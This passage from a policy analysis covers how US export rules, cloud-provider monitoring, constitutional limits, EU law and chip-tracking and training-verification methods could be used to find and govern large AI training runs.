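When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the training reports lost their legal basis. The identity checks came from Trump's own 2021 order, so BIS could have continued with them, but it doesn't seem to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted.

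Attention then shifted to Chinese companies that rent American chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was partly meant to restrict China's use of data centers in other countries, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. BIS announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that without the rule, no American export control would restrict renting out cloud computing.

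Suppliers still had some duty to ask questions. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes guidance under which a company might need a license to supply chips or support to a cloud provider if the company knew the provider would use them to train models for customers based in China or certain other countries. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, recipients of advanced chips that BIS licenses for export to China itself must screen remote users with KYC procedures.

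On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a broader rule that formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. Suppliers now need a license for any data center in the world that exceeds a threshold of computing power and serves companies headquartered in China, Macau or other listed countries (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Overseas data centers with these customers must also identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

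The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". Export rules define total processing performance, or TPP, as a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so about 750 such chips would reach the threshold. Those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of their peak speed. The rule therefore covers computing far below the scale of frontier training. That makes sense if the purpose is to deny American chips to Chinese companies, but it would be a poor way to find the most capable models.

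The US House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A voluntary report could expose a customer as much as a compulsory one, and providers would have more discretion over whom to name.

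The November rule mostly depends on who the customer is, but it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. To apply that exemption, someone has to find out what a customer is running.

### What a provider can see without reading content

Heim and colleagues studied how much cloud providers could work out about their customers from information they mostly have already. They interviewed six commercial providers and reviewed the privacy policies of others. Billing records show the type and number of chips and how long a customer had them. The provider can also measure a cluster's power use and the traffic between its machines. Some providers record how busy each chip is and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Providers normally don't look at the customer's code or data.

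Together, these measurements can indicate the type of work. In 2024, a large training run typically used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The chips exchanged data in regular patterns, but little traffic went to or from the internet. A model answering the public's questions should look different, because requests arrive over the internet and demand varies over the day. Scientific simulations can use the same chips, but they also tend to leave distinctive patterns.

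The simpler way for providers to estimate total compute is from chip-hours, as above. They can also use counters on the chips, or measurements of power and data traffic, to estimate how many operations the chips actually performed. Both methods give only an upper limit for any one model, because a customer may have used the chips for several jobs. Egan and Heim noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself, so a provider that reported every customer whose total reached 10^26 operations might be reporting models trained with as little as 2.5 × 10^25.

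The evidence that software can classify this work reliably is limited. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study that used records from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. The classifier was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used, which is a different task from picking out frontier training among everything else in a commercial cloud. The researchers had also produced most of the labeled examples themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than a real provider's. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

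A provider also cannot tell from these measurements what data a customer trained on, which safety tests it ran or what the model can do.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier would mostly flag the wrong people if a provider ran it on every account. Suppose there are 1 million accounts, of which 10 are carrying out training runs that the law covers, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag

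999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent customers.

If the screening also caught all 10 relevant runs, only about 1% of the flagged customers would be ones the government was looking for. A false-alarm rate of 5% would put about 50,000 innocent customers on the list.

The results are much better if the provider first excludes everyone who rents too few chips to train a frontier model. Suppose that leaves 200 accounts, including the 10 relevant ones. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms, which the provider could resolve by contacting the customers before reporting anyone. Heim and colleagues recommend a process of this kind, in which large customers declare what they are doing, software checks the declarations against the measurements, and staff follow up on doubtful cases.

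A high threshold therefore protects more people than a better classifier would. If officials lowered it until 10,000 accounts qualified, the same 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms. Under the 2024 rule's reporting terms, reporting each false alarm would have given the government that customer's payment details and login times. The provider would also be less able to investigate every case by hand, so it would be more likely to send the reports and leave officials to review them.

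### Confidential computing

If officials can't tell from outside measurements what a customer is doing, they may want the provider to look at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing can make this impossible, because the chip keeps the customer's data inside a protected area that the provider can't read, even during processing. Nvidia's H100 AI chip and recent data-center processors from Intel and AMD have this feature. Hospitals and banks have reasons to want it, as do AI companies that worry about theft of their models.

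Confidential computing doesn't hide the size of the order, the length of the rental or the electricity used, so a provider could still enforce a compute threshold. But it would prevent providers from complying with a law that required them to inspect training data or identify the model in use. The government would then have to drop that requirement or forbid some customers from using confidential computing. A ban would make frontier models easier to steal, which seems a poor trade when governments also want developers to guard their models better.

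The same technology might eventually let a customer prove a particular fact, such as having run a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

### Computing outside the large clouds

Customers could also try to stay below a threshold by dividing their work among providers, as some bank customers divide their deposits, so that each provider sees only part of the total. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, but antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors, and a shared list of customers would be another sensitive database. Egan and Heim mention cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

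American providers' reports would miss other work. The 2024 rule did not treat American companies' foreign subsidiaries as American providers, and a customer could also use a foreign cloud company. Some specialized models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need little compute. Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme would miss these models, because with a threshold low enough to catch them, the government would collect too much information to be useful.

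The most important gap is that leading developers such as Google and Meta run their own data centers, so no outside provider can report on their use of those chips. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply to a company's internal use of its chips, and Egan and Heim thought this would probably need a new executive order. Biden's 2023 order partly closed the gap by requiring owners of large clusters to report them directly, but Trump revoked it.

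## What the US Constitution would let a monitoring law demand

If Congress wanted cloud providers to help find dangerous AI training, its law would have to survive two parts of the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Suppose Congress considered four orders to a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft:

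1. Report how many hours of compute each large customer used, and who the customer is.
2. Report any training run that the provider already knows to be malicious.
3. Search all customers' work for malicious training runs.
4. Build a way to decrypt data that customers have protected.

In *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article, Lu (2025) argues that the government could require reports of plain usage figures but probably could not compel broad searches or decryption. No court had decided a case about compute monitoring, so Lu drew on rulings about phones, email and images of child abuse. Later rulings have strengthened the argument against broad searches, but the argument against compelled decryption is much more open to dispute.

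### Hours of compute and customers' names

The third-party doctrine, which leaves bank customers with little constitutional protection for their records, probably covers a cloud provider's billing records too. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to checks and deposit slips that investigators had obtained from a man's bank, holding that he had taken the risk of the bank passing them on. Three years later, the Court extended the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lu compares compute usage to those numbers, because a provider needs usage figures to run its business and the figures do not disclose the customer's data.

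The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than bank slips do, and that nobody can carry a phone without creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the bank. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. On June 29, the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining the data was a search. It left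 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine remains. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* reads the decision as ending it for a wide range of everyday digital services. But the Court did not overrule the 1976 bank case. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and the majority did not answer. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally cannot expect privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole.

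The usage report would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because a record that a company rented 10,000 chips for 104 days is much more like a bank deposit slip than a record of someone's movements. Adding IP addresses and login times, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would be riskier because these begin to resemble location records. Appeals courts have generally treated IP addresses as unprotected. One distinguished them from phone location records because a user has to do something to generate them, but that distinction is weaker after *Chatrie*.

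Providers also have rights in their own records. In 1974, the Supreme Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to the reports on large cash transactions. But in 2015, it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. Congress would therefore be safer requiring a fixed report than letting officials browse a provider's accounts.

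The usage report should also survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when the government compels speech, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. They are more lenient when a law makes businesses disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, the required information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the duty to disclose it must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest without being unjustified or unduly burdensome. Providers already record chip-hours and customers' names, which are facts, and Lu expects courts to accept national security as the interest.

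### Malicious runs that the provider already knows about

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government. It does not apply to a company that looks through its customers' files for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company is acting as a government agent. Most of the relevant law comes from cases about child-abuse images, which companies detect by computing a short code, or hash, from each file. If the hash matches that of a known image, the two files are almost certainly the same.

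In *United States v. William Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the 1976 bank case of the same name, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files in a Gmail account. Google had found two files that matched known child sexual abuse images and reported them, as federal law requires. The court found that Google had not performed a function that traditionally belongs only to government, since shopkeepers have long investigated theft. The government had not compelled the scan, because the law required Google to report images it knew about but not to look for them. Google also had its own business reason to keep such images off its services, and it had not cooperated with the government closely enough to share responsibility.

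Other appeals courts put more weight on whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own interests. That test can be easy to pass. In 2021, the Seventh Circuit accepted a brief statement from Facebook that it had an independent business purpose for its scanning.

Lu concludes that a duty to report only known malicious training would not make a provider a government agent, and that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal met this condition. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is doubtful because the proposal treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A cautious provider might have started searching customers' work to avoid a penalty, and could not easily claim afterwards that it had searched for its own reasons. In a 1989 case about drug tests for railroad workers, the Supreme Court treated railroads as government agents even for tests that federal rules allowed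 but did not require, because the government had encouraged the testing. Congress could reduce this risk by defining knowledge narrowly and stating that providers need not search.

The First Amendment raises a different problem because "malicious" can be a matter of opinion. If a customer tells a provider's staff that it is training a model to break into hospitals, the provider can report the conversation as a fact, but a law that requires it to report whether a model could help hackers would force it to guess. Lu argues that such judgments may fall outside *Zauderer* and face stricter review.

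Once officials receive a report, they may want to open the customer's files. The private-search doctrine lets them repeat, without a warrant, a search that a private company has already done, as long as they learn nothing more. Courts disagree about whether a hash match is enough when no employee has viewed the file. In the 2020 case, the Sixth Circuit said it was, because nobody disputed the trial court's finding that a match made the file's contents virtually certain. The Fifth Circuit had reached the same result in 2018, and *CA11*, a case note on the site FourthAmendment.com, reports that the Eleventh Circuit has now joined them. The Ninth Circuit ruled the other way in 2021, as did the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024).

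For AI training, officials would probably need a warrant even under the Sixth Circuit's rule. A hash match links a file to an image somebody has already seen, whereas a software flag that a training run is malicious is a guess. Officials who opened the data to check that guess would learn much that the software had not established.

### Searching every customer's work

A law that ordered providers to search would almost certainly make them government agents. Lu reasons that a company could hardly claim independent motives for a search it began only because a new law required it. Providers might point to their terms of use, which already ban many harmful activities, but they do not seem to inspect the models their customers train.

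A court would then ask whether the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the customer must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. Customers who encrypt their data, or use confidential computing to hide it from the provider, easily show this expectation. Lu compares encryption to a locked briefcase, whose owner keeps Fourth Amendment protection for its contents.

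Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, rejected that comparison in 2001, arguing that encryption resembles a foreign language or a code. If the police lawfully obtain a letter in a language they cannot read, he said, they need no further permission to translate it, and the writer has no constitutional right to keep them from understanding it. Lu, drawing on other scholars, replies that anyone can learn a language but only the holder of the key can open a well-encrypted file, so encryption shuts people out as a lock does.

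Customers may not need to win this argument, because courts have begun protecting stored data whether or not the customer encrypted it. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people can reasonably expect privacy in email held by an internet provider. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) compared files in a Google Drive account to papers in a filing cabinet. Google had reported 156 files, of which its staff had opened 31. A detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant, which the court held was an unlawful search. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court described emails and documents on Google's servers as things a user reasonably views as their own. That remark did not decide the case, but it makes Lu's position on training data stronger than it was in 2025.

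Whether the same reasoning protects a frontier developer is less certain. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were about records that can expose a person's private life, while a company's training run mostly exposes trade secrets. Lu answers that training data can include confidential health and financial information. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote in *Chatrie*, would have asked whether the data was Chatrie's property, an approach that might suit companies better. He noted that Chatrie could edit the data, delete it and exclude others from it. Cloud contracts typically leave customers in control of their data, so a developer could make a similar claim. Gorsuch also thought the government carried out a search when it made Google look through Chatrie's data, before any officer read the results.

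#### Consent through terms of service

The government might argue that customers had agreed to the search, but courts are divided on this too. In 2020, a federal judge in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft scanning his OneDrive folders by accepting terms that let the company examine them to enforce its rules. The court in *Warshak* was skeptical that ordinary terms could remove a customer's protection. The Fourth Circuit agreed in March, even though Google's privacy policy had warned that the company might analyze files for illegal content. In 2014, a New York judge found consent only where the terms made clear that the provider would actively help the police.

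Lu found no such statement in the terms of the three largest cloud providers, so customers probably have not consented under the approach in *Warshak* and *Lowers*. Congress could order providers to add such a statement. But consent has to be voluntary, and a customer who faced the same compulsory clause at every provider would have a good argument that their consent was not.

#### Ways to defend a general search

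In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) argues that the extent of a search depends on the information it exposes to human beings, expressly or by implication, and not on how much data passes through a filter. This theory would help the government. If a program scanned a million accounts and showed officials ten, the government would have searched far less than a million people's data. The theory seems right for a perfectly accurate filter, but a real one would also expose innocent customers through false alarms. It is also uncertain whether courts will accept the theory. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) told the Supreme Court that obtaining Chatrie's records was probably not a search of his papers, but the Court ruled that a search had occurred.

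A court order covering every customer would be hard to justify, because a judge needs probable cause and the warrant must describe specifically what officers may search. The closest comparison is a keyword warrant, which requires a search company to identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase, such as the address of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* notes that rulings on such searches were scarce before *Chatrie*. The Fourth Circuit's decision on the warrant in that case should help clarify what judges may authorize.

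The government could also argue that it needs no warrant because it is regulating safety, not investigating crimes. In the railroad case, the Supreme Court upheld drug tests done without warrants or individual suspicion because their purpose was to prevent accidents. It has also allowed warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses, such as junkyards. Lu does not explore this defense, which could work for inspections of a few licensed frontier developers. It is a poor fit for a search of every cloud customer, because most are not in a closely regulated business and the search would aim to catch wrongdoers.

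Foreign customers may have no Fourth Amendment protection. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. That ruling is harder to apply to data that a foreigner keeps on a server in Virginia, but Congress would face less constitutional risk if it limited searches to customers abroad.

A customer who shows that a search was illegal may gain little in a criminal trial. Lowers lost his appeal because months and several intervening events separated the illegal search from the discovery of the evidence against him. Chatrie may lose because the officers relied on a warrant in good faith. Providers and customers would do better to ask a court to block a monitoring law before it takes effect.

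### Building a way to decrypt protected data

The 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI nearly tested the last of the four orders. A federal judge ordered Apple to write software that would bypass the security features of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple asked the judge to withdraw the order, arguing in part that the government cannot force a company to write code it objects to. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so no court settled the question.

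Forced decryption can count as compelled speech only if the code is speech. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That case involved a professor who wanted to publish code, whereas a cloud provider uses code to run a service. Several scholars argue that code written only to make a machine work is not protected. Lu responds that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, and that a compulsory backdoor would force the provider to contradict that commitment.

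This is the step in Lu's argument most open to dispute, because it could turn many ordinary product rules into speech cases. For example, a carmaker that advertises speed could argue that a compulsory speed limiter contradicts its message. A 1994 law also already requires something similar of telephone companies. They must design their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls, although they need not decrypt messages for which they hold no key.

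If a court did treat the code as speech and applied strict scrutiny, the provider would probably win. Lu accepts that security is a compelling interest, but a backdoor into every account would endanger a vast amount of data to find a few dangerous runs. In the Apple case, by contrast, the government could say that it wanted to open only one phone. Offenders could also avoid the backdoor by dividing their work among providers or adding their own encryption.

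The Fourth Amendment offers less protection here, because building a tool is not a search. If Congress required a backdoor but let officials use it only with a warrant for a particular customer, much of the privacy argument against a general search would no longer apply. The security risk would remain, because a thief could exploit the same weakness. Apple's main argument in 2016 was that no statute authorized the order, and a new act of Congress would remove that objection. A company fighting a backdoor requirement, which could do more damage to security than any other demand, may therefore have to rely on the least settled constitutional protection.

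### Laws that require published risk assessments

The First Amendment also bears on laws such as California's SB 53, which make developers publish information about their own models. Release dates, test scores and the names of outside evaluators fit *Zauderer* well because they are facts. An assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe fits less well, because it is a prediction and experts disagree sharply about such predictions.

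Lu does not discuss SB 53, but the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, has repeatedly ruled against laws that require companies to give opinions. In 2023, it rejected a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, it reached the same conclusion about a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material. Businesses had to give those assessments to the state's attorney general only on request, so a reporting requirement may be unconstitutional even if the reports are not made public.

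California could distinguish SB 53 from these laws. The social media and children's laws drew companies into judging what other people say online, while SB 53 deals with deaths, injuries and property damage that a company's own product might cause. Developers also choose their own methods and are free to conclude that the risk is low, unlike the glyphosate sellers, who had to print a warning they thought was false. That freedom was not enough in *NetChoice*, where businesses also wrote their own assessments. But companies selling shares have long had to discuss the risks of their business, and a court might see a developer's risk report the same way.

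The parts of SB 53 that call for test results and incident reports are therefore safer than the parts that call for judgments about catastrophic risk. If a court struck down only the requirements for judgments, the public would still learn which tests a company had run and what it had found, but not why the company considered those results acceptable.

### How European law differs

The US Constitution may give a customer no protection if a court finds that no search took place. European Union law has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data whoever holds it, so a provider needs a legal basis even to pass on a customer's name. A statute can supply that basis, but the statute must be necessary and proportionate to its aim.

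The EU's highest court applies this standard to metadata as well as content. In 2014, it struck down a law that made telecommunications companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and internet connections for at least six months. It has since allowed broad retention in limited circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. A European duty to report a few very large compute customers would probably be acceptable, particularly since the data protection rules mostly cover people, not companies. A duty to log and report every small customer would be much harder to defend, even if nobody looked at what the customers were computing.

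Europeans also have an argument against compulsory backdoors that is more direct because it does not depend on whether code is speech. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled against a Russian demand that the messaging service Telegram help decrypt users' messages. It found that weakening encryption for everyone disproportionately interfered with private life.

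## Tracking chips and checking computation without reading the data

Officials would have less reason to search customers' work if chips produced trustworthy records of where they were and how much they had computed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would take a small step toward this by requiring a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries such as China. Researchers have designed more ambitious systems that would let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model or its data.

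### The Chip Security Act

The bill is a response to smuggling. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

Later drafts have loosened the tracking requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in the chips themselves. Two months later, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted periodic audits at the customer's site, or certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the department a year. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip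 Security Act* that any one of about four methods would be enough under that version, and the department would choose which. The Act could therefore take effect without any chip reporting its location.

Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date can return chips before the inspection, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits. The department could solve this by picking dates at random.

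An August 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would also have required companies with export licenses to notify the government about chips that went missing or ended up in the wrong place. Because the requirements would have been part of export law, a company that ignored them would probably have faced the existing penalties for export violations.

The committee vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, but the bill has not become law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, several sources cited in the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) expected the Senate's version to include it. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defense bill that month while the Senate's remained stalled. In mid-November, the Act was still one of three chip bills under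 consideration for the Senate version, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

### Measuring distance by delay

The strictest method in the bill relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

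maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2.

A reply over fiber after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Radio and laser links through the air are faster than fiber, at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume a limit of 1,500 kilometers.

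A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China or on Hainan, the large island off southern China, whose south coast is almost 2,000 kilometers away. The same response time from a landmark in Hanoi wouldn't rule out China, because the border is only about 140 kilometers away. To rule it out, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds, even assuming the signal travels no faster than light in fiber, and the chip might need that long just to compute its signature. Regulators could improve the estimate by placing landmarks next to large data centers, or by measuring from several landmarks and finding where the circles of possible locations overlap.

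The check also depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could leave a small computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip running in Shenzhen. Smugglers could also disconnect the chip. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken, in storage or in a secure facility with no internet connection. The method is therefore best for confirming that honest customers still have their chips, and for identifying unresponsive chips that investigators should ask about.

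A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If those chips were where their licenses allowed, they would all pass a location check. Officials would have to rely on November's remote-access rule, which requires data centers with such customers to identify them.

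### Nvidia's tracking tool and the backdoor dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor that would give outsiders hidden access. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it did, and wrote a few days later that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that even a proposal to track chips can reduce American suppliers' sales.

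Nvidia argued that any built-in control would give hackers a way in. It cited the Clipper chip, part of a 1993 US government plan to encrypt telephone calls while keeping copies of the keys for investigators. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could use the chip's encryption while blocking investigators' access.

Nvidia's position on tracking has since changed. In December 2025, it announced data center monitoring software that could locate its GPUs (the chips that do most AI work). Customers could choose whether to use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately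 that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On November 30, the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang in private, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. They can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that describes the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's opposition to tighter controls. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. The company announced no penalty for neoclouds that refuse, though it could presumably stop supplying them.

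Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't remove the worry that governments could repurpose it. Once officials can locate a chip, they may want the power to turn it off. In 2025, Foster described a plan that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to the defense bill that called for an assessment of ways to verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed" (Huizenga (2026)). Verifying illegal access would require information about the people using the chip, because signal delays can't show whether somebody used it illegally.

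Supporters can reply that a location check gives outsiders no control over a chip. The chip only has to sign a random number, and the software that does this needn't accept any other command. Nvidia says its monitoring software only reads data from the chips, and it planned to publish the code that runs on customers' machines so they could inspect it. Nvidia's chips already accept software updates signed by the company, so a government could try to force Nvidia to send a harmful update even without a tracking law.

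I think that reply works for location checks but not for remote shutdown, because a stolen key or a mistaken order could disable a hospital's or bank's computers.

Congress could reduce the risk by forbidding shutdown features and the use of location records for anything other than export enforcement. The bill's open-ended list of acceptable methods includes neither restriction.

The records reveal private information about few people. The location of a GPU in a Malaysian data center, for example, reveals nothing personal about anyone. But the 2025 text defined covered chips by export categories that also include the fastest gaming cards, so a record could reveal where someone lives.

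### Proving facts about a training run

A regulator needs more than the location of the chips to learn about a training run. Four methods could provide further evidence while hiding most or all of the run's content.

| Method | What an inspector learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Signed usage records | How many operations each chip performed, and when | The code, the data and the model |
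| Recomputed snapshots | Whether the declared code and data really produced the declared model | The parts nobody checks, and the rest too if both sides trust the machine that does the checking |
| Secure hardware | That a chip ran a particular program and produced a particular result | The model and data that went into the program |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a stated calculation is correct | Any input the developer chooses to hide |

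#### Signed usage records

A chip could count its own operations and sign the total with its secret key. An inspector could then add up the totals from every chip in a cluster to find how much compute the cluster had used, instead of estimating it from the chips' speed and the length of the rental. Like an estimate from billing records, though, the sum wouldn't show whether the chips had trained one model or several.

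Monitoring would take negligible computing power, since chips already have counters that engineers use to measure performance. But those counters weren't designed to be secure against an owner who wants to falsify them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. They found the approaches promising but said many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Separate devices might appeal to a country that distrusts American chips, because both sides of an agreement could help design and inspect the devices.

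#### Snapshots that an inspector can recompute

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check what a training run had actually involved:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a hash of the model weights in its memory, where the owner can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps full snapshots of the model, along with the training code and data.
3. An inspector picks some chips at random and asks the developer for snapshots that match their hashes.
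4. The inspector starts from one snapshot, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that it leads to the following snapshot.

Checking a few chips can reveal a large secret run. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them secretly, an inspector who samples 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. But the inspector has to know the chips exist. Shavit therefore wanted governments to keep a register of who owned them, and some proposed treaties would rely on similar registers.

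Repeating the training is more expensive. In the first section's example, a model with 400 billion parameters is trained on 10,000 chips. One snapshot of its weights would take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and hourly snapshots over 104 days would add up to 2 petabytes. Storing them would cost little compared with the training itself, which would cost roughly $50 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer had lied about 30% of the hours, an inspector who repeated ten random hours would almost certainly notice. If it had lied about only 1%, the inspector would have to repeat about 300 hours for a 95% chance of catching it, which would cost about $6 million. A developer could therefore hide a short period of training on dangerous biological data more easily than the training of a whole model.

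Repeated calculations also don't always match, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. An inspector therefore has to allow small differences, which a cheat could exploit. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large, already trained model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. After they fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Nobody has publicly demonstrated Shavit's full scheme on a frontier training run.

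Inspectors would also need the data used in the hours of computation they repeat, and that data could include users' conversations. They could rerun the computation on an isolated machine at the developer's site that reports only whether the snapshots match.

#### Secure hardware

Confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from a cloud provider, can also help verify computation. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran and the result. If the program is a required safety test, it can be run without revealing the developer's model weights or the regulator's test questions to the other.

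This is the most mature of the four methods. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard audit tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware, so neither the auditor nor the developer had to trust the other with its secrets.

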